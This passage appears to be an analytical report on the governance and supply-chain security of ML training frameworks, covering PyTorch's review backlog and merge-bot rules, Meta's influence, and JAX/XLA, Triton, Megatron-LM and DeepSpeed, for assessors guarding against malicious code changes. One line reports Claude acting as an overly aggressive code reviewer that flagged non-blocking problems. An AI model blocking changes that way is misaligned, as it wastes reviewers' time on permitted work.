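The number of approvers matters more when there are more contributions to approve. Five years ago, PyTorch could handle outside contributions by hand. Yang, writing as ezyang (2021), described a rota on which one person looked through the pull requests from one-time contributors, made sure each had a reviewer, and sometimes merged the simplest ones. The team hadn't automated this because assigning reviewers by hand wasn't much of a burden.

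PyTorch's *PR Count increase as of May 2026* (2026) reports that by 7 May 2026 the group that sorts incoming pull requests was under "significantly increased pressure". Submissions had risen from both regular and new contributors, but merges hadn't kept up. The post offers two explanations as conjecture: many of the new pull requests are low quality, and the project already had too few reviewers for extra submissions to lead to extra merges.

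To illustrate the second explanation, suppose reviewers can properly handle 200 pull requests a week and arrivals rise from 200 to 300. Either the backlog grows by 100 a week, or the reviewers get through all 300 by spending a third less time on each. A growing backlog annoys contributors, but hurried reviews are worse for security. The lag in merges suggests that PyTorch's reviewers mostly let the backlog grow, but it isn't proof, because a count of merges can't show how carefully anyone read the code.

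Contributors have complained about the queue. In July Partha-Shankar, in *Workflows never approved for a week*, asked for someone to let the tests run on a small fix that the project had sorted and labelled about a week earlier. Another forum post, *PR review help*, describes a wait of more than three weeks without a review or permission to run the tests, even though the contributor had tagged Desmaison and another autograd maintainer. PyTorch's forum index for the autumn includes a thread about having no way to escalate when reviewers don't respond. These complaints show that some outsiders wait weeks for a maintainer to let their tests run, but they can't be used to estimate the typical wait, because people whose changes go through quickly don't start threads about it.

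AI coding tools are one cause of the increase, though it is hard to say how much they contribute. In a playbook that PyTorch (2026) published on 30 May, Yang writes that many pull requests to the project are now AI-authored and that human review is the bottleneck. The playbook doesn't give a percentage, and commit histories can't provide a reliable one because a commit under a person's name may contain code that a model wrote. For the same reason, the share of commits by top contributors is becoming a worse guide to who understands the code.

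The playbook is meant to protect reviewers' time while keeping human review. Authors must read every line they submit, whoever or whatever wrote it, and answer reviewers' questions themselves, not through a model. Reviewers should put routine questions to an AI before asking the author. Anyone who wants to submit a large batch of AI-written fixes needs agreement that it is worth the reviewing time. PyTorch does not allow AI-written code in its main repository unless a human has reviewed it, although team members are experimenting with unreviewed code in separate repositories. An assessor should check whether a training run imports any of those experimental packages, because the main repository's review figures don't apply to them.

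Yang also describes a planned open-source version of RADAR, which Meta already uses internally to estimate how risky changes are and automatically approve the low-risk ones. In PyTorch, it would approve changes only from maintainers who already have approval rights over the files concerned. Yang says the aim is to remove friction, not lower the standard, and that RADAR's approvals at Meta have been good, but gives no error rate. Changes the tool accepts would involve one human instead of two. That is probably fine for a corrected comment, but whether it is fine for a one-line change to a kernel depends on how well the tool recognises risk. An assessor should ask for evidence of this and count automatic approvals separately.

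Another proposal would give the owners of a part of the code a chance to look at every change to it. A pull request would wait for an owner's endorsement, but after a set time it could go ahead with an ordinary review. This would help most where several owners are active, because if a module's only maintainer is on holiday, the waiting period could run out before anyone with specialist knowledge has seen the change.

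Tools that save reviewers time can also concentrate approvals. mergedog guides approved pull requests through testing. ezyang built it so that one maintainer could run many copies in parallel, and uses it that way. A maintainer with such a tool can get more outside changes merged than one without it, and so may have a larger share of the approvals. That maintainer will also be recorded as having approved changes that Claude edited after the approval.

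Recruiting more maintainers would relieve the pressure more directly, but the project is selective. PyTorch's *Notes from Recent Core Maintainers Meetings (22'Q4 and 23'Q1)* (2023) reports that at a March 2023 meeting, the core maintainers accepted two of four nominees and moved several inactive maintainers to emeritus status. Using AI to review code has its own drawbacks. In a post listed on PyTorch's developer blog on 30 October 2026, Yang explains that Claude had been too aggressive as a code reviewer and needed guidance on which problems should block a change. Each false alarm of that kind takes time that a human could have spent reviewing other code.

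## Judging PyTorch's governance and Meta's influence over it

Meta created PyTorch and handed it to a foundation in 2022, but still employs at least four of PyTorch's nine core maintainers. Anyone who relies on PyTorch for a training run should know how much Meta can still decide and which project rules would stop a malicious change, whoever wrote it.

### A foundation for money, maintainers for code

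PyTorch's business and code are governed separately. The PyTorch Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation, handles the business. Its purpose is to "raise, budget and spend funds" for open-source projects around PyTorch, according to *The PyTorch Foundation Charter* (Linux Foundation, amended February 2025). Legally, PyTorch is a "series" of LF Projects, LLC, whose policies cover the project's trademarks. Contributors keep the copyright in their code and license it on terms that let anyone copy and modify it, so neither Meta nor the Foundation could take the existing code away from its users.

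Companies pay to join the PyTorch Foundation, and Meta's share of its governing board has shrunk with each new seat. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* lists six companies on the first board: AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia. The Foundation had 33 members by February 2026 (PyTorch Foundation, 2026). In May, Mitchell's *Alibaba Cloud joins PyTorch Foundation as Platinum member* (2026) reported that Platinum, the top tier, includes a board seat. Nine more members joined in October, and the PyTorch Foundation's *Announcements* page lists Nebius, Nscale and Shopify as the new Platinum members.

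The Foundation has also grown, from four hosted projects in February 2026 to six now: PyTorch, DeepSpeed, vLLM (which serves finished models to users), Ray (which spreads programs over many machines), Helion (a language for writing kernels) and Safetensors (a file format for model weights). Each project has its own maintainers. A Technical Advisory Council, chaired by Luca Antiga of Lightning AI, coordinates between projects.

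Business and code are less separate in practice than in the charter. The PyTorch Foundation reports that it has been moving PyTorch's download site to a new delivery network and improving the CI machines, with engineers and hardware from Meta, AWS, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia. People with no authority to approve code may therefore have access to the systems that test or distribute it. An assessor should ask who holds the credentials for those systems.

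### The written rules

Maintainers hold their positions as individuals. Under the rules PyTorch published with version 2.1, no company has a reserved seat or can buy a say in technical decisions, and maintainers have no term limits. Core maintainers can veto any decision by a module maintainer. If the core maintainers can't agree, a lead core maintainer decides. The rules also called this person the BDFL ("benevolent dictator for life"), but PyTorch had dropped that label from its list of maintainers by June 2026.

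A 75% majority of the core maintainers can remove the lead. With nine of them,

0.75 × 9 = 6.75,

so removal takes seven votes, and three opponents can block it. If the lead can't vote, removal takes six of eight, and three opponents can still block it. Meta's four or more core maintainers could therefore protect a lead by voting together, though nothing in the rules obliges them to.

The governance rules are also ambiguous about who can remove core maintainers. One passage makes the lead responsible for "confirming or removing core maintainers", while another gives the final decision on removals to the core maintainers as a group. It isn't clear whether a lead who was about to lose a vote on their own removal could first remove some of the voters. Colleagues who trust each other would probably sort this out, but the ambiguity could matter in a serious dispute, when trust is lacking and a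 rule for removing the lead is most likely to be needed.

The rules for code are lighter, since one maintainer's approval is enough to merge a change. Review by someone who knows the area is "strongly" preferred, and a relevant expert may revert the change if none was consulted. Larger changes, such as new features or the removal of support for a platform, need a public discussion first. A malicious change would presumably look small and routine, so it would need only the one approval.

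### The merge bot and its rules file

The merge bot reads the actual permissions from a file. In 2022 the project made this file the authoritative list of maintainers because it "actually defines permissions", according to PyTorch's *Governance process been actualized. (#82736)*. Each rule in the file names parts of the code, the people or teams who can approve changes to them, and the tests that must pass.

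An undated copy of the merge script, which Meta published with ExecuTorch (PyTorch's software for running models on phones and other small devices), shows how the bot applies the file:

1. It looks for a rule that covers every file in the change.
2. It checks that at least one person on that rule's list has approved.
3. It checks the required tests. It can ignore up to ten failures if another tool has blamed them on unreliable tests or on something already broken in the main copy. If tests are still running, it tries again every five minutes for up to 400 minutes.
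4. It stops if the change has a counterpart in Meta's internal code that contains internal-only edits. Someone then has to merge it through Phabricator, Meta's internal code-review system.
5. It merges the change and records who approved it.

A change has to satisfy only one rule, for which one approval is enough. The force option still requires that approval and a check that the contributor has signed a licence agreement, but it skips all other tests. The bot manual's description of the option as merging "without checking anything" is therefore too strong. A forced merge also ignores any temporary halt on merging that the project has declared. According to PyTorch's *[mergebot] Update merge bot messages to explain flags (#82907)*, a forced merge takes one to five minutes, which leaves very little time for a second person to object.

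The script also doesn't check whether an approval came before or after the latest edit. GitHub has a setting that cancels old approvals when new code arrives, and an assessor should ask whether PyTorch uses it. ezyang's mergedog guards against this problem, but only for the changes it handles.

The permissions were broader in August 2022 than the published list of maintainers suggests. The version of the file in PyTorch's *[GHF][BE] Move merge rules to yaml (#84065)* has 21 rules. Most cover one area, such as the distributed code, where ten named people could approve changes. Two cover every file in the project. One lists the four core maintainers of the time, and the other, called "superuser", lists the GitHub team pytorch/metamates.

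"Metamates" is a name for Meta's employees. PyTorch's *[GH1] Add linalg related changes to merge rules*, which let outside experts approve changes to the linear algebra code, contrasts its new rule with the superuser rule, under which anyone on the metamates team could approve a change to any part of PyTorch. The merge rules file doesn't list the team's members, and looking them up requires read access to PyTorch's GitHub organisation, so an outsider who counted the names in the file would have missed them all. If the superuser rule still exists, the 57 active maintainers on the version 2.6 list could be a serious undercount of the accounts that can approve code. An assessor should ask for the current file and the size of any team named in it before relying on a count of maintainers.

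Another of the 2022 rules covered the folder that contains the rules file, so the people who could approve changes to the CI code could also approve changes to the list of approvers. PyTorch says new build and CI maintainers are still added to the rules file through a pull request. The merge script doesn't count the required votes or days, so another maintainer would have to notice if someone skipped the vote.

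PyTorch's CODEOWNERS file can also mislead an assessor, because it only determines who gets notified. According to a comment at the top of the file, a merge doesn't require approval from the people listed there. But the governance rules name the file as one of the places that list approvers, and some projects on GitHub use such a file to require approval from particular people.

### The link to Meta's internal code

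The FAQ in the version 2.1 rules says that only Facebook employees can trigger the commit process. The restriction existed because each merge also updated the company's internal copy of PyTorch. According to PyTorch's archived note for maintainers, an outside maintainer could request a merge by posting a command, and an on-call Facebook engineer would carry it out after "only cursory review".

The project loosened this arrangement one area at a time. PyTorch's *Add GitHub merge rules (#71514)* let changes to a few folders, including the CI code, go into the public project before Meta's copy. PyTorch's *Add merge_rule for "functorch" module (#96657)* later let outsiders approve changes to that module without anyone from Meta. The FAQ answer was out of date by version 2.1, because the merge bot had been in use since 2022.

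By mid-2026, contributors could merge approved changes themselves. In *PR stuck since a month*, praful-srinivasan-02 asked for someone to merge a change that had been ready for a month, and a developer replied that merging is "self-service" once a change has approval.

Meta's internal systems still play a part in merging changes to PyTorch. The merge script blocks changes with internal-only edits, but it skips that check when a Facebook bot account gives the merge command. It still requires approval in that case. Parts of the script also run inside Meta, where outsiders can't see how the company uses them.

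Whether a change stays in PyTorch also depends partly on whether it works with Meta's private code. In the playbook PyTorch published in May 2026, Yang describes reverts of outsiders' changes that had broken something inside Meta. The contributors received whatever part of the error message Meta could share and had to work out the rest. Yang proposes having an AI agent write a small public test that reproduces each failure, with a check that the test doesn't reveal secrets. Contributors would then know what they had broken, but their changes could still be reverted for breaking Meta's private code.

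According to the manual, only Meta employees could order a revert through the bot in 2022. The merge script instead accepts revert requests from the project's members and collaborators on GitHub, wherever they work. The script is undated, so it is safest to check who can revert a change today. If only Meta's staff could do it quickly, everyone else would have to wait for them in an emergency.

Meta's internal testing also has a safety benefit, because a large user may run into a bad change before it reaches a public release. But the testing would only help with flaws that affect Meta's own workloads, and outsiders can't check how thorough the testing is.

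An assessor can roughly estimate how much of PyTorch's code has a counterpart inside Meta by finding the share of a year's commits whose messages have a line beginning "Differential Revision". A pull request's description has that line when the request is linked to Meta's system, and the merge script copies the description into the commit message. The share would include outsiders' changes that Meta had imported for testing, so it doesn't measure how much Meta wrote.

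### The change of lead

Soumith Chintala stayed on as PyTorch's lead core maintainer after leaving Meta in November 2025, but Alban Desmaison now holds the role. The core maintainers voted to give it to Desmaison at a meeting on 2 May because Chintala wanted to step down, according to PyTorch's *Lead Core Maintainer Change*. The announcement doesn't give a year, but the vote was most likely in 2026, because PyTorch's maintainers page still listed Chintala as lead in its 5 March 2026 update and listed Desmaison by 5 June. However, the day of the week fits 2025 better, since the project's other recent meetings were planned for Fridays and 2 May was a Friday in 2025 but a Saturday in 2026.

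Desmaison works for Meta, and PyTorch's 2024 conference programme already listed him as a research engineer there. He began working on PyTorch near the project's start, during his doctorate at Oxford.

If the vote was in 2026, the person with the final say over PyTorch worked outside Meta for about six months. That is good evidence that the rule about individual seats is followed in practice. The vote then gave the final say back to a Meta employee, which doesn't break any rule and may only mean that the best-qualified person worked there.

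Chintala's farewell post, *Leaving Meta and PyTorch*, suggests that much of the succession planning happened inside Meta. He started planning his exit with his manager there a year before he left, and named seven colleagues who were ready to carry on without him. Three of them, whom he calls Suo, John and Jana, are not among the nine core maintainers, but he says they had joined the others "at the table" where decisions are made. The post was a goodbye to his team at Meta as well as to the project, so he may have been describing decisions about Meta's staff and plans. But those decisions are hard to separate from the project's own when one company pays so many of its developers.

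### How far Meta still steers the project

The best evidence of PyTorch's independence from Meta is that people outside the company can approve code and contributors can merge it themselves. Some of these approvers work on parts of PyTorch where their employers have an obvious interest. For instance, the 2022 rules file lists two approvers for the code that chooses the precision of calculations, and one of them has "intel" in their username. The June 2026 list includes a maintainer for AMD's chips whose username contains "amd".

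The PyTorch Foundation is weaker evidence of independence from Meta. Its board includes Meta's competitors, but the board has no authority over code. When Meta set up the Foundation, it promised that developers would work as before and that contributors and maintainers would keep control of technical direction. This protected PyTorch from interference by the new board members, but it also left Meta's engineers with the authority they already had.

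Most of Meta's influence probably comes from paying people to work on PyTorch. In 2022 it said it had committed hundreds of engineers to the project. They bring Meta's habits and tools with them, as the planned public version of RADAR shows. Meta doesn't need a vote to have this influence, and would keep it even if it were no longer the largest employer of core maintainers.

Meta is therefore still the most influential company in PyTorch, though it is no longer the only one that can merge code. For another AI developer, the most likely problem is that Meta's needs come first when there aren't enough reviewers. Sabotage by Meta seems unlikely, since it trains its own models with PyTorch and competitors' engineers can read the public code. An intruder in Meta's network is a more realistic concern, and the rules about company seats don't protect against one. An intruder could reach both the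 approvers who work there and the internal systems that exchange code with the public project.

### Rules that stop a change and rules that settle disputes

Most of PyTorch's governance rules deal with disagreements between people acting in good faith. The agenda in *Core Maintainer Meeting Aug 15th, 2025* (2025) covers roadmaps, new modules, new maintainers and disputes. The core maintainers meet every few months, but code can be merged in minutes.

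| Rule or control | Effect on a malicious change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One approval from a listed person | Stops it if the reviewer notices | One deceived or hijacked approver is enough |
| Separate approval lists for parts of the code | Limit how much code one module maintainer's account can reach | Core maintainers can approve any file; in 2022, so could a Meta team |
| Required tests | Stop it if it breaks something they cover | A forced merge skips them |
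| A stated reason for each forced merge | Leaves a record | Someone has to read the record, and the code is already in |
| Meta's internal testing | May expose it after the merge | Covers Meta's uses of PyTorch |
| Core maintainers' veto | Lets them remove it once somebody finds it | Doesn't help anyone find it |
| No company seats | None | Only prevents companies from buying formal authority |
| 75% vote to remove the lead | None | Settles disputes about leadership |
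| The Foundation's board | None | Has no role in approving code |

Only the first three can stop a malicious change before it enters the main copy, and all three depend heavily on the person who approves the change. GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests, so a merge normally involves at least two accounts, but only one has to belong to an approver.

The core maintainers' control of the GitHub organisation is itself a risk, because an administrator can usually change the settings that everyone else's safeguards depend on. The governance rules advise maintainers to "avoid pushing their changes directly" to the project and to use pull requests instead, but someone using a stolen account could ignore that advice. An assessor should ask whether GitHub's settings block direct changes to the main copy, and whether the block also applies to administrators.

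A second approval would help much more than any change to the voting rules. With the invented figures used earlier (57 approvers and a 0.1% yearly chance of hijacking for each), attackers had about a 5.5% chance of getting at least one account. Their chance of getting at least two is

1 − 0.999⁵⁷ − 57 × 0.001 × 0.999⁵⁶ ≈ 0.15%,

or about 36 times lower. The real improvement would be smaller, because hijackings aren't independent when many approvers share an employer, and a careless second reviewer adds little. Requiring the two approvals to come from different employers would deal with part of the first problem.

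PyTorch's reviewers are already overloaded, so requiring a second approval for every change is probably unrealistic. The project could require one only for forced merges and for changes to the rules file and the build scripts. These are a small part of the work, and one bad approval there could do the most to weaken the other controls.

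## Judging projects run by one company: JAX and XLA, Triton, Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed

Some other parts of the training stack depend much more on a single company than PyTorch does. Five questions bring out most of what an assessor needs to know about a project of that kind:

1. Who owns the repository?
2. Who can merge a change?
3. Is the public copy the original, or an export of the company's internal code?
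4. Who cuts the releases?
5. What happens if the company loses interest?

The question about exports is the easiest to overlook. If a company develops a project internally and publishes the result, outsiders can read the code but not the discussion that led someone to approve it.

### Google's internal route for JAX and XLA

Google leads the development of JAX but intended XLA to be more independent. Google's *RFC* (2022) proposed a group that would create a separate community and GitHub organisation for the compiler, and this became OpenXLA. OpenXLA then drafted governance rules modelled on PyTorch's, with core maintainers and no company seats. The draft still has passages marked "TODO" and is marked "effectively deprecated" at the top. By April 2026 OpenXLA had archived the repository of its community documents. IREE, another ML compiler, does have independent governance, through a technical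 steering committee under LF AI & Data, a Linux Foundation body.

In the absence of finished rules, the contribution guide is the best evidence of who decides. According to OpenXLA, a change to XLA goes through these steps:

1. A reviewer approves it on GitHub. Even project members need a review for their own changes.
2. Copybara, Google's tool for moving code between repositories, imports the change into the company's internal review system.
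3. Tests run there against private code from Google and other hardware vendors. GitHub shows whether they passed, and a Google engineer explains any failure.
4. Google merges the change.

Nine people from partner companies serve as co-maintainers, but Google still has to review and merge the changes they approve. It aims to do this for half of those changes within three business days of their approval and for 80% within five. The deprecated rules explicitly allowed only Google employees to trigger the internal part of the process.

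JAX works in a similar way. After reviewing a change, a maintainer marks it "pull ready", which starts a larger set of tests on GPUs and TPUs. The detailed results are private, and the maintainer tells the contributor about any failures. JAX's *Pull requests*, a list from May 2024, explains the label as "Ready for copybara import and testing". The list also includes changes opened by a Copybara bot, most likely because Google staff wrote them inside the company. The order of events is clearer for Orbax, a library that saves JAX models during training. According to its contribution guide, *How to Contribute*, a change merges automatically on GitHub once the team has approved and submitted it internally.

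The public JAX and XLA repositories are therefore probably closer to synchronised copies than to originals. JAX has moved from Google's own GitHub organisation to one called jax-ml since May 2024, but changes still go through Google's tests.

Counting merges by account, one of the measures of concentration described earlier, is misleading for JAX because an account called Google-ML-Automation merges contributors' changes. The count would credit a bot with decisions that people made, so an assessor has to ask Google for the approval records. The same account regularly updates JAX to new revisions of XLA, so a bad change to the compiler could reach JAX's main copy through a routine automated commit.

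Releases seem to go through the same process. The change that the user hawkinsp made to prepare JAX 0.4.28 in May 2024 also had the "pull ready" label.

Google is unlikely to lose interest in JAX and XLA while Gemini depends on them. If it did, other companies could copy the code, but they would not have Google's internal tests or most of the people who know how to interpret them. The nine co-maintainers would be the obvious people to take over XLA.

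### Triton, OpenAI and PyTorch's release calendar

Philippe Tillet started Triton in 2018 and joined OpenAI in 2020 to continue working on it, according to NVIDIA's *Philippe Tillet*. The code is in a separate GitHub organisation, triton-lang, but Triton's *Governance Structure* still lists Tillet as lead maintainer. A copy of that document in the documentation for Triton-Ascend, a version for Huawei's chips, lists eight core maintainers as of January 2025 but not their employers. A second maintainer, Thomas Raoux, also works at OpenAI, according to NVIDIA's *Thomas Raoux*. An assessor would have to look up the others' employers.

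Tillet, Triton's lead, settles disputes and can confirm or remove core maintainers. Triton's rules, unlike PyTorch's, include no vote to remove the lead. They also set no number of approvals for a merge, so an assessor should ask what GitHub enforces.

Other companies mostly take part in Triton through backends, which generate code for a particular maker's chips. The AMD backend is in the main repository and has its own maintainer, whom the core maintainers can overrule. The core maintainers also maintain the Nvidia backend. Intel's backend is in a separate repository, where Triton's governance rules don't apply, so anyone judging a training run on Intel's chips has to answer the five questions separately for that backend.

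PyTorch has a large influence on Triton's releases because PyTorch's default Linux wheel on PyPI requires one exact Triton version (3.3.1 for PyTorch 2.7.1, for example). Red Hat's *Torch downstream build does not depend on Triton* explains that the company's own builds of PyTorch lacked this requirement because PyTorch adds it through a setting on the build machine. Someone who read only the source code could miss it, so an assessor should check the finished wheel. Attackers can also exploit PyTorch's dependence on Triton, as they did in December 2022 by giving a malicious package the name of PyTorch's Triton dependency.

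Triton and PyTorch also share a release schedule. Triton planned versions 3.2, 3.3, 3.4 and 3.5 for January, April, July and October 2025, the same months as PyTorch 2.6, 2.7, 2.8 and 2.9. PyTorch's release rules require the matching Triton branch to exist, and PyTorch to have switched to it, at least a week before PyTorch creates its own release branch.

When a switch to a new Triton version goes badly, PyTorch has to delay its release or make an exception. In July 2025, trouble with a Triton update delayed version 2.8 by a week, according to PyTorch's *2.8 final RC & release postponed by a week* (2025). PyTorch's *update triton pin to triton 3.5* shows the team adopting the new branch with one test still failing and disabling that test until someone could fix the problem.

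OpenAI may not run all of Triton's releases. atalman, in *[v.3.3.1] Release Tracker*, set out which fixes could go into Triton 3.3.1. The same account approved PyTorch's switch to Triton 3.5. It most likely belongs to Andrey Talman, whom PyTorch's *FBTriton Infra* names as a member of PyTorch's developer infrastructure team. An OpenAI employee has the final say over Triton's code, but PyTorch's release staff appear to organise at least some of the versions that most people install.

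A developer may be running a modified version of Triton. Meta keeps a fork called fbtriton because the upstream project can't accommodate all of its features, chip-specific optimisations and urgent fixes. Its engineers continuously copy upstream changes into the fork, and AI agents sort them into low-risk bundles and riskier chains. OpenXLA also has its own fork. From version 3.7, companies can add their own compiler steps through plugins, which Triton loads while a program is running. According to PyTorch's *Triton Plugin Extensions*, a plugin can replace an entire stage of compilation. Whoever maintains such a plugin has as much power over the resulting kernels as Triton's maintainers, so an assessor needs a list of plugins as well as a version number.

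The forks would be useful if OpenAI lost interest in Triton, since Meta and OpenXLA already know how to maintain a copy. PyTorch has also begun to build an alternative. *pypi torch 2.13.0* describes a prototype that generates some important GPU operations through CuTeDSL, Nvidia's kernel language, instead of Triton.

### Nvidia's gatekeeping of Megatron-LM

Nvidia hosts Megatron-LM in its own GitHub organisation. NVIDIA's *Megatron-LM and Megatron Core* says the company developed the core library, Megatron Core, in an internal repository until December 2025, when it made all development and testing public. A training run on an older version therefore uses code that Nvidia reviewed privately.

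The move may not be complete. Petrakian's *CI/CD Guide* describes how Nvidia's developers start tests for the project on the company's internal GitLab system. The guide may be out of date, or Nvidia may run private tests alongside the public ones. An assessor should ask which tests can block a merge.

According to *Contributing to Megatron-LM*, NVIDIA welcomes small fixes from outsiders and asks them to discuss large changes first. Contributors must sign off each commit to certify that they have the right to submit it. They can't start the tests, so an on-call NVIDIA engineer does that with a comment naming the exact commit. This should prevent code added later from running before anyone has looked at it.

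Megatron-LM assigns expert reviewers using a file called CODEOWNERS, which in PyTorch only determines who gets notified. Changes to Megatron Core then need a second, lighter review. Once all required reviewers have approved, any member of the mcore-engineers team can merge the change, according to NVIDIA's *How to Submit a PR*. Requiring two reviews is stricter than PyTorch's single approval, provided that one person can't give both.

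Nvidia also runs nightly and weekly tests that check for large changes in loss, speed or memory use. These could catch a malicious change that leaves the program running but makes training worse. However, Nvidia's *Oncall Overview* warns that even improvements make the tests fail. Engineers who often have to accept new results as harmless could also accept one caused by a malicious change.

Nvidia publishes Megatron-LM's core library as a Python package and decides what each version supports. In March 2026 it announced that version 0.17.0 would drop Python 3.10 and that software built on the library would have to move to Python 3.12. Nvidia has a strong commercial reason to maintain Megatron-LM, because the library helps customers use more of its GPUs, but it has less reason to keep old chips or rival hardware working well.

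### DeepSpeed after Microsoft

DeepSpeed's original team is already much less connected to Microsoft, which created the project. Olatunji Ruwase co-founded and led DeepSpeed at Microsoft but now works for the data company Snowflake, according to Snowflake's *Olatunji (Tunji) Ruwase*. Microsoft's *DeepSpeed* page still lists him as team lead, so it is worth checking the date of a company's web page before relying on it for someone's employer.

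Microsoft gave up formal control of DeepSpeed in stages. The project had a technical steering committee by December 2024, and it was an incubation project at LF AI & Data before it joined the PyTorch Foundation in 2025. According to PyTorch, the Foundation's hosted projects adopt its open governance model and get operational support.

The more visible change is in who writes the code. Navigara's *DeepSpeed* (2026), a dashboard from November, ranks the project's most significant commits since January 2025. Seven of the top eight have sign-offs from addresses at Anyscale, Snowflake or Intel, and the other has a personal one. Masahiro Tanaka, who wrote four of the eight and signed three of those from Anyscale, accounts for 33% of all commits. The dashboard lists only five active engineers, a count that probably excludes occasional contributors. Some of this spread of employers comes from people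 changing jobs, so it would be a mistake to credit it to the Foundation.

The Foundation also hasn't solved the project's testing problems. On 4 November 2026 Ruwase merged repairs to a failing set of tests. Two of the test jobs on Amazon's cloud were disabled, so they couldn't check the repairs. The full suite had a time limit of 180 minutes, but it had taken about 234 minutes on four Nvidia H200 GPUs. Ruwase, who wrote the change, reported that the suite passed on other machines, which is useful but not independent evidence.

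DeepSpeed's tests matter because its bugs can damage a model without stopping the run. In October 2026 Ruwase fixed one in the code that measures the size of the gradient. DeepSpeed recorded an infinite or invalid result as −1. When it combined the results from several groups of weights, it squared each one, so a group that had failed on its own came out as

√((−1)²) = 1.

The gradient looked healthy, so the optimiser applied an update that it should have skipped. Someone with time and knowledge of the code had to notice the error. A foundation can hold a project's accounts after a company leaves, but it doesn't automatically supply such people.

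### What company control prevents

A stranger who wants the right to merge code into XLA or Megatron-LM has to get a job at Google or Nvidia. Years of good contributions, like those in the xz case, could make an outsider at most a trusted contributor or an XLA co-maintainer. An employer normally knows its staff's legal names, checks their backgrounds and can end their access on the day they leave. The sign-offs and licence agreements from outsiders are much weaker checks, because they cover the right to license the code but don't prove who wrote it.

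Documented cases of employment checks stopping a takeover are hard to find because attackers who give up leave little public trace. The checks also don't prevent a paid reviewer from missing a malicious change submitted by an outsider. A co-maintainer's approval might make such a miss more likely at XLA, if Google's reviewers are less careful with changes that a trusted partner has already reviewed.

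Paid reviewers can promise quick responses that volunteers can't. NVIDIA expects Megatron-LM's expert reviewers to respond within one business day, and tells the engineer on call to contact a reviewer's manager after two days of silence, while some PyTorch contributors wait weeks. But NVIDIA's deadlines are targets, not measured waiting times, and Megatron-LM has a backlog of pull requests going back years. OpenXLA describes its reviewers as "already overloaded" and reports a large extra load from AI-generated code. It accepts such code only if it is labeled and its author understands it in detail, while JAX bans AI agents from submitting changes on their own.

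Internal testing is a clearer advantage. Google tests changes to XLA on private workloads before merging them, whereas Meta's tests of PyTorch may find a problem only after the merge. Both depend on the test systems working. Meta's engineers found that a bug had made one internal system skip basic tests of fbtriton without raising an alarm. They now run tests on several systems so that one failure is less likely to hide a bad change.

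### What company control costs

Employment checks don't stop a malicious employee who passes them. In October 2024, ByteDance said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a model's training. The case didn't involve a shared framework, but it shows that sabotage by an insider is a practical concern. XLA requires review even for members' changes, which makes it harder for one employee to act alone. This helps less against an intruder in Google's network, who might compromise both the author's and the reviewer's accounts, or the automation that publishes their work.

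A company can also withdraw staff from a project without consulting the people who depend on it. In May 2025 Microsoft laid off several of the engineers it had paid to make Python faster, even though PyTorch and JAX both depend on Python. DeepSpeed's founders fared better because other companies wanted to employ them, but the maintainers of a small kernel library might not find new employers as easily.

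Private review is the drawback that affects assessors most directly, though how much depends on whom they work for. Google can read its own review records, so the secrecy has very little effect on Gemini's team. Another developer that trains with JAX can inspect the finished code but can't tell how carefully Google checked it, or whether anyone raised a concern. It could ask Google for the approval records of the files it uses, though Google might well refuse a competitor.

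Company control probably lowers the overall chance of a malicious change, because there are far more strangers than employees, and an employee is easier to identify and prosecute. But an outside assessor has to rely on what the company says to judge much of the remaining risk.

| Question | JAX and XLA | Triton | Megatron-LM | DeepSpeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the repository? | Separate organisations, jax-ml and OpenXLA, with Google in the lead | A separate organisation, triton-lang; OpenAI employs the lead maintainer | Nvidia | The PyTorch Foundation hosts the project |
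| Who can merge? | Google | Ask for the list of accounts; core maintainers have the final say | Nvidia's mcore-engineers team | Committers, under a steering committee |
| Is the public copy the original? | Probably a synchronised copy of Google's internal code | Yes, but Meta and OpenXLA keep forks | Yes, since December 2025 | Yes |
| Who cuts releases? | JAX's developers, apparently through Google's internal route | PyTorch's release staff, for at least some versions | Nvidia | Ask the steering committee who holds the publishing credentials |
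| What if the company loses interest? | Users keep the code but lose Google's tests and reviewers | Existing forks and other companies' engineers could continue | Users could fork it but would need their own reviewers | Engineers at other companies already do much of the work |
| Main benefit of the arrangement | Private tests before each merge | Several companies know the code | Two stages of review for the core library | No single company can close the project |
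| Main concern | Outsiders can't see much of the review | One person can remove core maintainers | Nvidia controls every merge | Few active engineers and disabled tests |

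## Depending on Nvidia's CUDA libraries, cuDNN and NCCL

Nvidia distributes several of the libraries that PyTorch calls on Nvidia chips only as compiled files, which contain machine instructions without the source code. Outsiders therefore can't read the source of these libraries, although they can read Google's and Nvidia's open-source code, much of which the companies review in private.

### The open and closed parts

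On an Nvidia GPU, PyTorch calls the CUDA runtime to reserve memory and start kernels, and the runtime passes these requests to the driver. Most of the arithmetic in training a language model is matrix multiplication, which PyTorch can run using cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of linear algebra kernels.

| Component | Job in a training step | Can outsiders read the source? | Licence and outside changes |
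|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Controls the chip | Only the part that runs inside the Linux kernel | Open licence for that part, Nvidia's own terms for the rest |
| CUDA runtime | Reserves memory and starts kernels | No | Nvidia's own terms; outsiders can only report bugs |
| cuBLAS | Multiplies matrices | No | Same as the CUDA runtime |
| cuDNN | Computes attention and other common operations | Only a thin layer that calls the library | Nvidia's own terms for the library itself |
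| CUTLASS | Supplies templates for matrix kernels | Mostly | Open-source licence (BSD) for most of it; Nvidia decides which proposals to accept |
| NCCL | Moves and adds numbers between GPUs | Yes | Open-source licence (Apache 2.0); Nvidia decides which proposals to accept |

CUTLASS has an open licence, but Nvidia originally released the compiler for CuTeDSL, a language used to generate CUTLASS kernels, only as a compiled package. PyTorch 2.14 can use kernels generated this way.

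NCCL is the easiest of these to inspect. Nvidia changed the source code's licence to Apache 2.0 in version 2.29.7, according to NVIDIA's *NCCL Release Notes* (2026). NVIDIA's *Getting Started* also lists a separate software licence agreement, so a company should check which terms cover the file it installed. Nvidia added a contribution guide in version 2.29.2, and NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.31.2* lists 17 GitHub pull requests, including a networking component from an Amazon team, though some of the others may be from Nvidia's own staff. Nvidia has often published new versions of NCCL as one large commit each, which makes it hard for outsiders to follow individual changes.

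### An all-reduce on four GPUs

NCCL adds up gradients with an operation called an all-reduce, in which each chip contributes a number and every chip receives the total. Suppose that four GPUs have computed gradients of 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the same weight. The total should be 20 and the average 5. One way to get there is to pass a running total around a ring:

1. GPU 1 sends 2 to GPU 2, which adds its own 4 and gets 6.
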